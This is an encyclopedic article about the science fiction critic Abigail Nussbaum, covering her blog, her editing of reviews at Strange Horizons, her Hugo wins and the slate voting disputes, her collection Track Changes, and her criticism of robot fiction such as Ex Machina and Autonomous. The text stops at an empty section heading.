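# Abigail Nussbaum: science fiction critic and author of Asking the Wrong Questions

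## The blog and the reviews at Strange Horizons

Abigail Nussbaum (born 1981) is an Israeli critic of science fiction and fantasy who works as a software engineer in Tel Aviv. Since 2005 she has written about books, film and television on her blog, Asking the Wrong Questions. She edited the reviews at the online magazine Strange Horizons for four years, and in 2018 she joined the American political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, where she writes mainly about popular culture. *Track Changes*, a collection of her reviews, came out in 2024. She won the Hugo Award for Best Fan Writer in 2017 and 2025. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) vote on the Hugos every year, and the fan writer award goes to someone who writes about the genre free online or in publications that pay little or nothing.

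The category exists because science fiction has always drawn much of its criticism from amateurs. Readers argued about books in home-made magazines from the 1930s on, and in the 2000s much of the argument moved to blogs. Niall Harrison, then the incoming editor-in-chief of Strange Horizons, pointed out in Vector's *All Change* (2010) that even that magazine runs on volunteers and donations. A critic in this field can therefore hold a day job in software without being at a disadvantage, as long as readers trust her judgement. Nussbaum's readers did early on, and in the magazine's poll for 2010 they voted her best reviewer, ahead of Harrison and the critics Adam Roberts, Matthew Cheney and Farah Mendlesohn. She reported the result with some disbelief in *At Strange Horizons* (2011).

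In the *SF Encyclopedia* entry on Nussbaum, the critic John Clute writes that her pieces give a first impression of "being in safe hands", because she knows science fiction and fantasy deeply and draws on that knowledge readily. But he finds it can be disconcerting when, as sometimes happens, she plainly enjoys a book as a story and then, partway through the review, marks it down for its handling of an issue such as feminism.

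Nussbaum's readership is wide only by the standards of a small field. After the 2024 Worldcon, she described interest in criticism there as "very niche" in *Critical Friends Episode 12*, part of Strange Horizons' podcast about reviewing. Her evidence was that year's Hugo vote, in which two collections of reviews, one by Harrison and one by the late Maureen Kincaid Speller, finished at the bottom of their category.

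### Asking the Wrong Questions

Nussbaum came to reviewing through fandom. In the late 1990s and early 2000s she took part in online groups devoted to *The X-Files* and *Harry Potter*. Many members wrote stories about the characters, but Nussbaum kept almost entirely to analysis, which fans now call "meta". She later joined Readerville, a message board about books, and started Asking the Wrong Questions on 14 July 2005. She recounted this history in a round table marking twenty years of reviews at Strange Horizons, where she said she started the blog because she had plenty of opinions and nowhere to air them, especially at length.

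It was a good moment to begin, because book blogs were at their height and writers were taking the genre in new directions. Some wrote what critics called the New Weird, which mixed fantasy, horror and science fiction, and others wrote slipstream, which sits between genre and mainstream fiction. Bloggers answered one another's posts, and Nussbaum used her reviews to work out what was happening in the field and where she stood in it. The field then went through RaceFail, a long and bitter online argument about racism and cultural appropriation in science fiction and fantasy. Nussbaum says that it made her aware of questions that were new to her and changed how she judged books.

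At the end of 2010, Nussbaum looked through her reading lists and was mortified to find that she had read almost no science fiction by women. She drew up a reading list and began posting about it on her blog in January 2011, starting with Joanna Russ and then Gwyneth Jones. In June 2015 she finished a longer project, reviewing the science fiction of the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, which had taken nearly ten years. That year she read 44 books, about a third of them science fiction, which was more than usual for her. She also wrote about *Mad Max: Fury Road*, the musical *Hamilton*, the superhero series *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones*, and the short fiction on her Hugo ballot.

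When the blog turned ten, Nussbaum was amazed by the number but not that she was still writing. Other blogs had closed, however, which ended the long exchanges she had enjoyed, in which one post would prompt another. She told the round table that most surviving venues for reviews are commercial, and that most of those she reads keep to between 500 and 1,000 words. In Strange Horizons' *Critical Friends Episode 5*, she doubted that a critic could still start a quarrel, since nobody reads a 2,000-word review to get angry about it.

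Her own writing changed too. Rereading her early posts, she notices how hard she worked to place each book in its cultural moment and among other people's reviews. Her later pieces are more self-contained. She regrets that critics talk less about movements and influence than they did, but she prefers a review that a reader can follow without remembering that month's arguments. By 2024 she had written nearly a thousand pieces, not all of them reviews. Nussbaum (2024) explained in *Announcing Track Changes* that she spent almost a year choosing and re-editing nearly sixty of them for *Track Changes*.

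### Reviews editor, 2010 to 2014

A few months after the blog began, Harrison, then reviews editor of Strange Horizons, invited her to write for the magazine. Her first review there, of Maureen F. McHugh's story collection *Mothers and Other Monsters*, appeared on 5 December 2005. Her author page on the magazine's site lists about eighty pieces between then and July 2025. Most are on single novels, films or television series. In 2008, 2013 and 2016 she also reviewed the whole shortlist of the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the year's best science fiction novel.

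In 2010 the editor-in-chief, Susan Marie Groppi, stepped down. Harrison replaced her, and Nussbaum took over Harrison's post. Nussbaum's own biography, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Abigail Nussbaum*, dates her start to 2011, but Clute dates it to 2010, and the announcements made at the time support Clute. Groppi's resignation took effect on 1 November 2010, according to Locus' *Strange Horizons Announces New Editor-In-Chief* (2010). Harrison named Nussbaum as his successor the same day, adding that he couldn't imagine being more comfortable with anyone else in the job.

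A reviews editor chooses which works to cover, finds a reviewer for each, and works with the reviewers on their drafts until they are ready to publish. Strange Horizons usually published three reviews a week. In one week of November 2010, it published Nick Hubble's review of a collection of Gary K. Wolfe's criticism, Michael Levy's of a young-adult novel by Hiromi Goto, and T. S. Miller's of two works about artificial intelligence, Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* and Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*.

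Nussbaum had revised her own drafts by instinct, and if something felt wrong an editor could help her see why. Two months into editing other people's reviews, she admitted that she was struggling to explain to reviewers how a piece had missed its point. She also asked on the magazine's blog what a reviews department is for. It can try to be a paper of record, covering the important names at the centre of the genre, or it can promote little-known writers and accept that it has a bias.

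Under Nussbaum, the magazine reviewed novels by well-known writers, including Banks's *Surface Detail* and *The Long Earth* by Terry Pratchett and Stephen Baxter. In February 2013 she also started Short Fiction Snapshot, a feature that reviewed a single short story every two months, beginning with Charlie Jane Anders's "Intestate". In the Strange Horizons editorial announcing her departure, Harrison credited her with recruiting Nina Allan and Sofia Samatar, and with the honesty and rigour of the reviews over four years.

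Harrison was a friend, and farewell editorials tend to be generous. Erin Horáková, a critic who joined when the magazine wanted more women among its reviewers, gave a less polished account at the round table. Under Nussbaum she learned to be cogent, which meant giving readers enough detail about a work to judge her opinion of it, and setting out the material and her reading of it at the same time. Horáková chafed at this and found Nussbaum stricter than she would have liked about the form and scope of reviews, but she called the tension largely productive.

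Nussbaum stood down at the end of 2014. Speller, Aishwarya Subramanian and Dan Hartland took over the department, and Harrison advertised for a fourth editor to handle film, television and games. Nussbaum was contributing again by March 2015, when she reviewed Zen Cho's story collection *Spirits Abroad*. She has also written for the Los Angeles Review of Books, The Guardian, Locus and New Scientist. She has written more than forty entries, some 30,000 words in all, for the online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which also carries Clute's entry on her.

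### How she reviews a book

Nussbaum says she has never written a review without finding something to criticise. She finds a book with no faults the hardest kind to write about because it gives the critic nowhere to start. But she distinguishes between a book's faults and her own dislike of it. Early in 2010 she reviewed Jesse Bullington's *The Sad Tale of the Brothers Grossbart*, which she had disliked from start to finish. Her first draft was a complete pan, but as soon as she finished it she decided that the book was not bad and she just did not like it. She threw the draft out and wrote another, saying that Bullington had done what he set out to do extremely well, and that the book was not to her taste but might be to the reader's.

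She does not accept the reverse, that anyone who dislikes a book must be the wrong reader for it, and thinks people say this to shut criticism down. She also does not take a book's politics on trust. If a novel is supposed to be about the exploitation of labour and all the labourers in it are middle class, she wants to know what the author is really saying about labour.

Strange Horizons published Nussbaum's review of Emily Tesh's *The Incandescent* on 14 July 2025, twenty years to the day after she started the blog. The novel's heroine, Saffy Walden, teaches at an English school for young magicians. Nussbaum starts with Tesh's previous novel, the Hugo-winning *Some Desperate Glory*, which broke most of the conventions of young-adult adventure but kept teachers in the background. The new book breaks that convention too. Nussbaum outlines her judgement by the end of the second paragraph. She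 finds Tesh's idea so fruitful that it is both the novel's strength and its weakness, because Tesh has a great deal to say about fantasy, teaching and class and can lose her way trying to fit it all in.

Walden is the school's Director of Magic, and readers meet her filling in a risk assessment form with a box for demonic possession. She guards the pupils against demons, sits through budget meetings and advises on university applications. Nussbaum notes that magic here is both a dangerous power and a subject like Classics, which may be more useful to pupils as a sign of privilege at an Oxford or Cambridge interview than for anything they learn from it.

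Her warmest praise is for the teaching. She singles out a seminar in which a teacher steers a class of teenagers towards certain ideas while leaving them free to develop their own. She also admires Tesh's fondness for the pupils. Tesh treats sixteen and seventeen as ages when people should have room to make mistakes and change their minds, unlike much young-adult fantasy, which treats those years as the defining moments of a life.

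The plot begins when Walden's pupils summon a demon far too strong for them. It is the same demon that Walden and another pupil summoned when she was at the school herself, and only Walden survived. Tesh finishes this story by the halfway point, though many writers would have made it a whole novel. Nussbaum reads the second half most closely. Tesh writes that Walden wears her adulthood like armour, and Nussbaum finds the image very attractive but points out that armour can also work as a mask. Walden has secretly bound a demon to her service, which she tells her pupils never to attempt. She claims that teaching has turned her into an ancient crone, and soon afterwards remarks that school brings out everyone's inner teenager. Nussbaum allows that both can be true, but she takes them as signs that Walden is a "bullshitter" who likes to lecture and smooths over the details.

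Nussbaum then turns to social class. Laura Kenning, who runs the school's security, compares the place to a theme park and asks whether the children think it is normal. Another character asks Walden why, if she wants to make the world fairer, she isn't teaching maths at a struggling state school. Nussbaum acknowledges that there are scholarships, that the pupils' troubles are real, and that Walden neither built the system nor has the power to change it. She still concludes that Walden is teaching on "easy mode".

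Her main objection is to another demon that appears in the second half. The first helped to bring out Walden's character, but she thinks this one distracts from it. By then the characters have talked so much about what is wrong with British education that demons seem the least of anyone's problems. She asks why anyone is still talking about demons if poverty is the real danger the school protects its pupils from. In a footnote, she adds a smaller doubt, that the school's magical police seem to come from American public schools rather than English private ones.

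This is the mid-review turn from story to politics that Clute describes, but Nussbaum doesn't object to Tesh's politics. She wants more of them and thinks the fantasy plot gets in the way. Someone who picked up the book for the demons could fairly make the opposite complaint. But hers is more than a matter of taste, because she judges the second half against the first, where Tesh had made demon and character work together. On that basis she finds the novel "straining at its seams", which she counts as a kind of compliment, and she ends by asking other authors to take the magical school seriously as a story about education and power.

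She had already covered the book in a few lines for The Guardian that May. On her blog, in *The Incandescent by Emily Tesh at Strange Horizons* (2025), she compared writing that short notice with writing the long review. A short notice forces the critic to get to the point, she wrote, and hers was that this was one of the best fantasy novels of the year. The long review doesn't rank the book that way, and anyone who read only that review would probably think she liked the book a little less than she did.

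She introduced the review to a third set of readers in *The Incandescent by Emily Tesh* (2025) at Lawyers, Guns & Money. She added a comparison with *Adolescence*, a Netflix drama with an episode set in an ordinary, run-down school where the teachers have given up and the children expect no one to protect them. Nussbaum thought Tesh's pupils were better off than these children, despite the occasional risk of being eaten.

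## Track Changes and the awards

The Hugo for Best Fan Writer is for work from the previous calendar year, and Worldcon members choose the winner in two stages. Members of that year's Worldcon and the one before can each nominate up to five people. Then that year's members rank the finalists. The administrators count the first choices, drop whoever comes last, move each of those ballots to the next name on it, and repeat this until one of the last two finalists wins. Voters can also rank an option called No Award, meaning nobody below it on their list deserves a Hugo, and the winner has to beat it in a final runoff.

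For a long time the award went to people who wrote for print. David Langford, who publishes the newsletter Ansible, won it every year from 1989 to 2007. By 2014, when Nussbaum first reached the ballot, the nominations were going to people who wrote online. The Daily Dot pointed out that the shortlist that year had more women than men for the first time since 1974. The novelist Kameron Hurley won. The other finalists were Liz Bourke, Foz Meadows and Mark Oshiro, and only Oshiro had been a finalist before.

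### The slates

The next two ballots were very different, because organised campaigns had found a weakness in the nominating stage. Most nominators spread their choices across hundreds of candidates, so a fairly small group that agrees on five names can take all five places in a category. The novelist Larry Correia started a campaign called Sad Puppies in 2013. His picks that year included his own novel *Monster Hunter Legion*, according to *I read the Hugo nominees*, a fan's history of the dispute (edschweppe, 2015). Supporters complained that the Hugos rewarded left-wing "message fiction" over good stories. In 2015 the writer and publisher Vox Day added a second list, Rabid Puppies, and asked his followers to nominate the works on it "precisely as they are".

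Black Gate's *The 2015 Hugo Nominations* states the objection carefully. Its author publishes lists of recommended stories every year and does not mind others doing so. But he thought it was wrong to urge people to vote for a specific slate, as the Rabid Puppies openly did.

The Sad Puppies put forward five fan writers for the five places. One of them, Matthew David Surridge, turned down the nomination and gave his reasons in *A Detailed Explanation*. The other four (Dave Freer, Amanda S. Green, Jeffro Johnson and Cedar Sanderson) reached the ballot, and Laura J. Mixon was the only finalist from outside the slate.

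Six days after the announcement, Nussbaum (2015), in *The 2015 Hugo Awards*, called the nominations dispiriting but was encouraged by the response. People had quickly agreed that the campaigns had crossed a line, and many supported voting No Award over everything the Puppies had nominated. She suggested trying to put together a decent set of winners from the remaining nominees. In Best Fan Writer, Mixon was the only finalist not on the slate, but Nussbaum announced that she would vote No Award there too.

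Mixon won anyway. Members cast 5,950 final ballots that year, against 2,122 at the nominating stage, and gave no award in some categories. Both sides claimed victory, according to Women Write About Comics' *2014 Hugos Versus 2015 Sad Puppies*. Opponents had kept the slates' candidates from winning, and supporters said this proved the Hugos shut out anyone with the wrong ideology. Slates shaped the ballot again in 2016, when Johnson returned as a finalist and Mike Glyer, editor of the fanzine File 770, won.

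From 2017, each category had six finalists, but members could still nominate only five, so a single slate could no longer fill the final ballot. The administrators also began counting nominations differently that year. Worldcon 75's *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017) describes the new method. Each nominating ballot is worth one point, shared equally among the people it names. The administrators take the two nominees with the fewest points and eliminate the one with fewer nominations. They then share out the points again among the remaining nominees and repeat the process until six are left. Five people on the same slate therefore split their supporters' points.

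Nussbaum received the most nominations that year, 152 from 802 ballots. Glyer and Meadows had 122 each, Chuck Tingle had 90, Natalie Luhrs 84 and Johnson 80. These six became the finalists, and Nussbaum won the Hugo in Helsinki on 11 August 2017.

Johnson made that ballot with 80 nominations, while the blogger Camestros Felapton missed out with 81. Johnson's 80 ballots were worth a full 80 points at the end of the count, which can only happen if nobody who nominated him had also nominated anyone else still in the running. Felapton's 81 were worth about 45. Vox Day had 83 points from 83 ballots for Best Editor, Long Form, and a few other categories show much the same pattern. It looks as though the slate's supporters had switched to backing one name per category, which could still get them a place on the ballot even though the new system could stop them from filling it.

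### The book

*Track Changes: Selected Reviews* came out in August 2024 from Briardene Books, whose publisher is Niall Harrison, the friend who had brought Nussbaum to Strange Horizons. At the book's launch on 9 August, at the Worldcon in Glasgow, he interviewed her about it and the state of criticism. The 448-page book covers novels, short fiction, film and television.

Nussbaum divided the reviews among five sections, "Space", "Systems", "Places", "Bodies" and "Tales", and arranged each section chronologically. "Space" includes a 2006 review of M. John Harrison's novel *Nova Swing* and ends with a 2022 review of Emmi Itäranta's *The Moonday Letters*. A reader can therefore follow one subject through most of her career.

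The arrangement suits what she thinks old reviews are for. In a post from the convention on the day before the launch, also headed *Track Changes*, Nussbaum (2024) quoted from her essay for The Big Idea, a series on the novelist John Scalzi's site in which authors introduce their books. She had been asking herself which of her reviews were worth keeping. Rereading them could be painful, because the early ones were less well written and sometimes shockingly naive. But she could also see herself learning to support an argument with evidence, avoid digressions and write more briefly, though a blog would have let her go on for thousands of words.

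Nussbaum also noticed changes outside her own work. Ideas spread from one writer to another, and current politics appeared in the fiction. Her own politics shifted in response to events and to what other critics wrote. She decided that these changes were what lasted, and that a collection could record them. On this view, a review can be worth reprinting even if it isn't definitive, because it also preserves what a particular reader thought of the book when it was new.

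### What other critics make of her

Ian Mond, who reviews books for Locus, the field's trade magazine, wrote the most detailed review of the collection. He opens *Track Changes by Abigail Nussbaum* with one of her newer pieces, a March 2024 blog review of Francis Spufford's *Cahokia Jazz*, which he admires for being built like a mystery. In the long extract that Nussbaum (2024) posted as *Track Changes Reviewed at Locus*, he says he would like to report that her style and concerns had shifted over the years, but he thinks she "appeared on the scene fully formed", with her voice and interests as clear in her review of *Nova Swing* as in her review of *The Moonday Letters*.

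That is a compliment, but the book was meant to show how its author grew. Mond acknowledges that Nussbaum may see differences he doesn't. She also chose and re-edited these reviews herself, so he presumably didn't see her weakest early work. Anyone who wants to see her improve would do better to read the blog from the start.

Mond thinks Nussbaum begins by asking what a work says about the world we live in. She is much less interested in structure and voice unless they bear on a book's theme, and she quotes passages to support an argument, seldom for their beauty. He expected this focus to make the older reviews feel dated, but he found her views on marginalisation, the environment and capitalism as urgent as ever, which he blames on how reactionary Western countries have become.

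His examples include two films that he enjoyed more than she did. She faults *Interstellar* for passing over the collapse of Earth's environment in favour of the wonder of space travel. She compares *Arrival* with Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", which it adapts, and argues that the film loses Chiang's subtle treatment of free will. Mond says that all the reviews he discusses put politics and society first. The *Arrival* review doesn't really fit that description, since free will is a philosophical question and her complaint, as he describes it, is about how filming changes a story.

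John Clute is less warm about this habit in his entry for the SF Encyclopedia, to which Nussbaum also contributes. He finds her mid-review turns to politics disconcerting, but partly takes this back in the next sentence, calling the habit a "contextualizing rigour" that makes sense to anyone who believes the genre's future depends on understanding it. The two critics disagree mainly about when politics enters her reviews. Clute thinks she changes course halfway through, while Mond thinks the political question was there from the first line. Even if Mond is right, a reader who came for the story might still feel a turn.

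Nussbaum's essay for Scalzi suggests that she would side with Mond. She says that over twenty years a critic notices how ideas spread from book to book and how fiction reflects the politics of its time. If politics is already in the fiction, a reviewer who brings it up is still discussing the fiction.

Mond added on his own blog that he had said too little about her artistry in constructing a review. She swayed him even where he disagreed with her, and he called her a true artist who inspires critics like him. Mond writes for a magazine that has also published her, and Clute was describing a fellow contributor. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they are a reason to give some weight to the one reservation either of them expresses.

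### Prizes in 2025

*Track Changes* won the BSFA Award for long non-fiction. Nussbaum had been nominated for the association's non-fiction award before, but this was her first win. The book was a finalist for the Locus Award for non-fiction, which went to *Afro-Centered Futurisms in Our Speculative Fiction*, edited by Eugen Bacon, according to psocoptera's *2025 Locus Awards*. *Track Changes* was also nominated for a British Fantasy Award.

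*Track Changes* was a Hugo finalist for Best Related Work, a category that covers almost anything about the genre that isn't fiction. The other finalists included a YouTube video about a failed *Star Wars* hotel and a reading challenge on Reddit. Jordan S. Carroll's *Speculative Whiteness*, a study of science fiction and the far right, won the award, and *Track Changes* came fifth of six.

Nussbaum was disappointed, but in *The 2025 Hugo Awards* (2025) she said she was thrilled that a serious work of criticism had won. She also claimed some credit for her voters, whose ballots had gone "overwhelmingly" to Carroll once her book was eliminated. Seattle Worldcon 2025's *2025 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2025) mostly supports this. Of her 104 ballots at that point, 54 moved to Carroll and only 13 to the eventual runner-up, a report on censorship at the 2023 Hugos by Chris M. Barkley and Jason Sanford.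 Those transfers gave Carroll a net gain of 41 votes over the runner-up, more than the final margin of 20.

She was also a finalist for Best Fan Writer that year, but narrowly. Seattle Worldcon 2025's *2025 Hugo Nomination Statistics* (2025) lists 27 nominations for her, the fewest of the six finalists and far below her 152 in 2017. In the last round of elimination she had about 16 points and the blogger Tarvolon had about 19. But the rules eliminate whichever of the bottom two has fewer nominations, and Tarvolon had 23, so Nussbaum took the sixth place on the ballot. That place hadn't existed before the reforms that followed the slates.

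The vote then went as follows, leaving out No Award, which had 11 first choices.

| Finalist | First choices | Pendlebury out | Stuart out | Westin out | Sanford out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail Nussbaum | 104 | 127 | 139 | 161 | 212 |
| Camestros Felapton | 118 | 121 | 137 | 156 | 188 |
| Jason Sanford | 104 | 107 | 121 | 145 | – |
| Örjan Westin | 82 | 85 | 86 | – | – |
| Alasdair Stuart | 58 | 69 | – | – | – |
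| Roseanna Pendlebury | 48 | – | – | – | – |

Felapton had the most first choices, but nearly half of Pendlebury's supporters had ranked Nussbaum next, which gave her a six-vote lead. Her lead fell to two votes in the following round, before Sanford's ballots decided the contest in her favor. She then beat No Award by 344 to 17.

Nussbaum had thought a win so unlikely that she hadn't prepared a speech. On stage she thanked the voters and the other finalists, and said she took the award as recognition of how much criticism matters to the field. Afterwards she joked that the same hundred people, whom she named the "Nuss-Hive", had put her first in both categories, and that this was enough to win the smaller one. Her first-choice totals were close, at 104 and 102, though it's impossible to tell from the published counts whether they came from the same people. First choices alone would have left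 her behind Felapton, and she won the Hugo because voters who preferred someone else ranked her next.

She was not a finalist in 2026, when Sanford won.

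## Robots as workers and as women in her reviews, 2016 to 2018

Nussbaum won her first Hugo for her 2016 writing, which included a long blog post about the film *Ex Machina* and its female android. Her argument went back to the 2014 Worldcon in London, where she spoke on a panel called "The Gendered AI". According to the convention's description of the panel, which Jed Hartman (2014) posted in *My WorldCon schedule*, there is no reason for an artificial intelligence to express gender in human terms, yet gender or sexuality was central to the machines in *WALL-E*, *Her*, *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* and other recent films and series.

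Nussbaum (2016) argued in her review of *Ex Machina* that a gendered AI is nearly always female in practice, because people treat maleness as the default and writers rarely distinguish a male robot from a genderless one. She was more interested in where the gender comes from. Everyone assumes that Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, is a woman because she sounds like one, and the audience never learns what Samantha thinks about it. This reminded Nussbaum of trans people's experience in reverse, because a trans person feels a gender and tries to live it, while a fictional machine is given one by its makers and has to perform it. She didn't want to push the comparison further, since the machine in *Ex Machina* is a murderer.

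In Alex Garland's film a programmer, Caleb, visits the remote estate of his employer, Nathan, to carry out a Turing test on an android named Ava. A machine passes that test if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. Ava flirts with Caleb and asks him to help her escape. Nussbaum objects that the test makes no sense, because Caleb can see Ava's mechanical parts. Nathan answers this in the film by saying he wants to know whether Caleb will believe Ava is conscious even after seeing that she is a robot. Nussbaum's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Nathan ought to know already that his machines are sentient, because recordings show his earlier androids screaming to be let out and damaging themselves trying to get out.

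Nussbaum's best evidence about the two men is Kyoko, Nathan's housekeeper, who never speaks and who, as most viewers will guess, is also an android. Nathan insults her and uses her for sex, and she puts up with it. Caleb is uncomfortable, but he never asks whether she is a robot or a slave, and he is shocked when she shows him the machinery under her skin. Nussbaum concludes that Nathan's AI passed the Turing test within a day of Caleb's arrival, because Caleb easily believes that women, and perhaps Asian women in particular, will tolerate abuse. This is also a fairer test than the official one, since Caleb doesn't know he is taking part.

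Halfway through *Ex Machina*, Caleb finally asks Nathan why Ava looks female, but he words it as "Why did you give her sexuality?" Nussbaum takes this to mean that both men see gender as "something imposed from the outside in", and think anything with a woman's body and sexual function must be a woman. The men leave Ava only the weapons that go with this idea of a woman. She seduces Caleb, kills Nathan and walks out, leaving Caleb locked in the house, probably to starve. The journalist Laurie Penny had just argued in New Scientist that stories about female robots come from men's anxiety about how fully human women are. Nussbaum agreed, but thought the film raised the more basic question of what being a woman is.

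Nussbaum faults Garland for never showing what Ava makes of being a woman. When Ava studies her newly covered body in a mirror, viewers can't tell whether womanhood is a disguise to her or something she has come to believe about herself. In the comments, Nussbaum said she thought the film would have been a good deal better with a deleted scene that showed the world through Ava's eyes and stressed how alien she is. But she thought that a writer who makes female characters inscrutable, and then blames this on the stupid men around them, has still written a story in which women are "Other".

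Nussbaum also thought Garland had not fully considered race. Ava is white and dresses demurely, while nearly all the earlier androids are black or Asian and are naked. Kyoko dies helping Ava kill Nathan, and Ava then takes her skin from an Asian android but still looks white. Nussbaum was sure Garland knew that men had to be sacrificed for Ava's freedom, but she was less sure he had noticed which women were sacrificed for it.

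Chris Noessel catalogued 327 AI characters in films and television from 1927 to 2018 for *Gendered AI*, published on his blog Sci-fi Interfaces in 2019. About twice as many were male as female. But in his post on embodiment, he found that androids who could pass for human were more often female, and that female voices without bodies outnumbered male ones by eight to one. This gives some support to Nussbaum's view that a machine's gender is mostly a matter of how it looks and sounds. The characters who build the machines are also mostly men. University of Cambridge researchers identified 116 AI professionals in a century of films, and 92% were male.

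Noessel also expected female AIs to be more subservient, but to his surprise the *Gendered AI* figures on subservience (2019) showed no such pattern. His method may partly explain this, because he classified characters by their state at the end of the story. Ava, who spends almost the whole film in a cage, would therefore count as free.

The New Republic's *Fembots Have Feelings Too* describes *Ex Machina* as an attack on the way men harvest empathy, sex and care from women. On that reading, what Kyoko does for Nathan is work. Nussbaum said little about work in her post, but two years later it became her main subject when she wrote about robots.

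### Futures that function

Nussbaum had read and commented on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money for years before she began a guest series there, *A Political History of the Future*, on 14 January 2018. Her introduction described an irregular series, with each column covering one work, about how science fiction treats issues that the blog's readers liked to argue about, such as climate change, inequality and labour. She cared even more about how writers imagine societies ordered differently from ours. Most political science fiction is set in a dystopia or after an apocalypse, but she wanted "functional societies", even flawed or predatory ones. She also wanted authors to think through how a policy or institution would come about and how it would affect everyone living under it.

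A society can function and still be cruel. One of her examples was N. K. Jemisin's Broken Earth trilogy, whose people organise everything from their cities to their personal names around surviving constant geological disasters, and depend on terrible exploitation to do it. She admired the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale* but had no plans to cover it, because its politics don't hold together as a system. She left out *The Hunger Games* because, although its world is consistent, she found its story of resistance politically simple.

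Nussbaum's index to *A Political History of the Future* lists seventeen columns after the introduction, twelve of them from 2018. They cover the superhero film *Black Panther*, a computer game set on an abandoned space station, Malka Older's novels about the future of democracy and a webcomic about a world without men. The series then slowed, with two columns in 2019, one in 2022, and essays on technology billionaires and on AI in 2023 and 2024.

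### Owning robots, then owning people

The first work she discussed, on 4 February 2018, was *Autonomous*, a 2017 novel by Annalee Newitz, who co-founded the science fiction website io9. It is set in the 2140s, when robots have minds and belong to the companies that build them. The companies argue that making a robot, unlike having a child, requires an outlay, which the robot must repay with up to ten years of labour. Nussbaum explains that most owners manage to extend the term, and few robots last long enough to go free.

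She had seen enslaved robots in plenty of other science fiction, but the effect on humans struck her as new. In the novel, governments grant robots human rights but let indenture continue. After a decade of court battles, humans win the right to become indentured too. Equality between humans and robots makes it legal to own both, on the reasoning that if beings equivalent to humans can be indentured, there is no ground for refusing it to humans.

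Humans also have to compete with robots for work, and employers want them to behave more like machines. Poor families sell their children to indenture schools, where managers train them in obedience as though programming a robot. A new drug, Zacuity, makes people enjoy their jobs, but without careful dosing they become so addicted that they work themselves to death. Nussbaum concludes that once a society treats thinking beings as machines, it loses all distinction between machines and people. She finds the same idea in the title. We call a car autonomous when no human is driving it and take it for granted that people are autonomous, but in Newitz's world this has to be said of people too.

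A human agent called Eliasz and a new military robot called Paladin are hunting Jack, who pirates patented medicines and has started an epidemic by selling a copy of Zacuity. Nussbaum thought this chase was the weakest part of the book. Each time the reader returns to Jack, she is again feeling guilty and resolving to put things right. The agents interested Nussbaum more, because their chapters show how decent-seeming people keep such a system going. Eliasz once enforced the indenture laws in Las Vegas, where loopholes forced him to watch traffickers sell children. He likes his new job because no red tape stops him from helping people, but the people he helps are shareholders, and red tape might have stopped him from torturing suspects.

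Paladin's body contains a human brain, which Paladin uses to recognise faces and read emotions, much as a computer uses a graphics card. Eliasz assumes that the brain is who Paladin really is, and presses Paladin to look for its memories. The robots who assemble Paladin call the brain a "marketing gimmick" that Paladin could do without. It came from a soldier who was indentured to the same company and died in action before working off the debt, so the company is still getting a return on its investment in him.

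Eliasz and Paladin begin a sexual relationship. Eliasz can't bear the thought of being attracted to a man, and when he learns that Paladin's brain came from a woman, he asks to call Paladin "she". Paladin, who has no gender, agrees. Nussbaum had described much the same imposition in *Ex Machina*, but Newitz, unlike Garland, tells it from the robot's side, and Nussbaum thought Newitz did this well. She still liked the romance less than she suspected Newitz wanted her to, because Paladin's makers have programmed in loyalty and devotion to Eliasz. She sided with Threezed, an indentured young man travelling with Jack, when he remarks that every master loves having sex with a slave. Jack has slept with Threezed too, knowing that he was trying to secure his place with her.

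Other critics were kinder to Eliasz. Lee Mandelo (2017), in *Degrees of Ownership*, agreed that Paladin "in a sense, cannot consent", but credited Eliasz with seeking Paladin's consent as far as he could, and with buying Paladin's contract and ending it so that Paladin could choose. Niall Harrison, in a Strange Horizons review to which Nussbaum referred her readers, judged that Eliasz treats Paladin better than Jack treats Threezed. Newitz told Recursor.TV that the change of pronoun was meant to make readers uneasy, and compared the affair to a first relationship, in which people change themselves to please someone very attractive.

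That comparison rather supports Nussbaum's suspicion, since Paladin's devotion to Eliasz was programmed, unlike a person's devotion to a first boyfriend. The best argument for the romance rests on Newitz's idea of autonomy. Newitz told Lightspeed that a freed robot gets full access to its own mind and can rewrite its programs. Paladin could therefore remove the devotion, but stays with Eliasz anyway. Harrison was not entirely reassured, and thought that even a free Paladin avoids the uglier truth about the relationship, which Threezed faces.

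Nussbaum also suspected that the novel's economy wouldn't make sense if anyone tried to work it out, though she didn't try herself. Harrison did try with the drug companies. The poor in the novel vastly outnumber the rich, so at some point a company would earn more by selling cheaply to many people than by selling at a high price to a few. Newitz's companies never do this, and Harrison couldn't see why. Newitz had consulted economists, according to Literary Hub's *Annalee Newitz is Imagining the Future of Work*, but that doesn't explain why the companies keep their prices high.

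The doubt matters more in this series than in an ordinary review, because Nussbaum had asked for authors who show their work. She admitted that *Autonomous* was not quite the functional future she was looking for, but she didn't consider it a pure dystopia either, since the characters end up with something like freedom. She hesitated to call the book a warning, then decided the word might fit, given how heedlessly people were talking about a future without work.

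### Androids in a middle-class home

*Humans*, which she covered on 9 September 2018, starts from a similar idea but sets it in a comfortable British household, whereas in *Autonomous* the poor may have to sell their children. *Humans* ran for three seasons on Channel 4 and AMC. Androids called synths do most service jobs, and some become conscious. Tony Jones (2020), in *Humans (C4 2015-2018)*, describes the central family, in which the husband is about to lose his job to a robot and the wife is a busy, successful lawyer. The family also owns a synth, so they are customers of the technology that threatens them.

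Nussbaum thought the middle-class focus of *Humans* produced some interesting variations on a familiar premise. Others had noticed this focus from the start, and The Independent's *Humans, Channel 4* had "middle-class angst" in its headline. She later addressed a drawback of the focus in her 2022 column on *Severance*, a series about office workers, where she argued that writers often make a dystopia by taking something that already happens to other people and imagining it happening to the privileged.

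In 2018 Nussbaum was more taken with how little fighting there was in *Humans*. Synths are strong and quick, but she described them as more fragile than people in practice, because a beating that a human would recover from can destroy one. She thought this made sense for what are basically household appliances, which owners would expect to replace after a few years. The characters therefore have to solve most of their problems by talking. Laura, a lawyer, takes up the cause of synth rights, and a synth named Mia becomes a figurehead for the conscious ones, while another, Niska, finds all the talking infuriating. Nussbaum often found the series more thoughtful and tougher-minded than *Westworld*, a more widely discussed drama about sentient robots. But she was disappointed that the third season fell back on worn-out conventions about a despised minority with special powers.

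### The machine as a person

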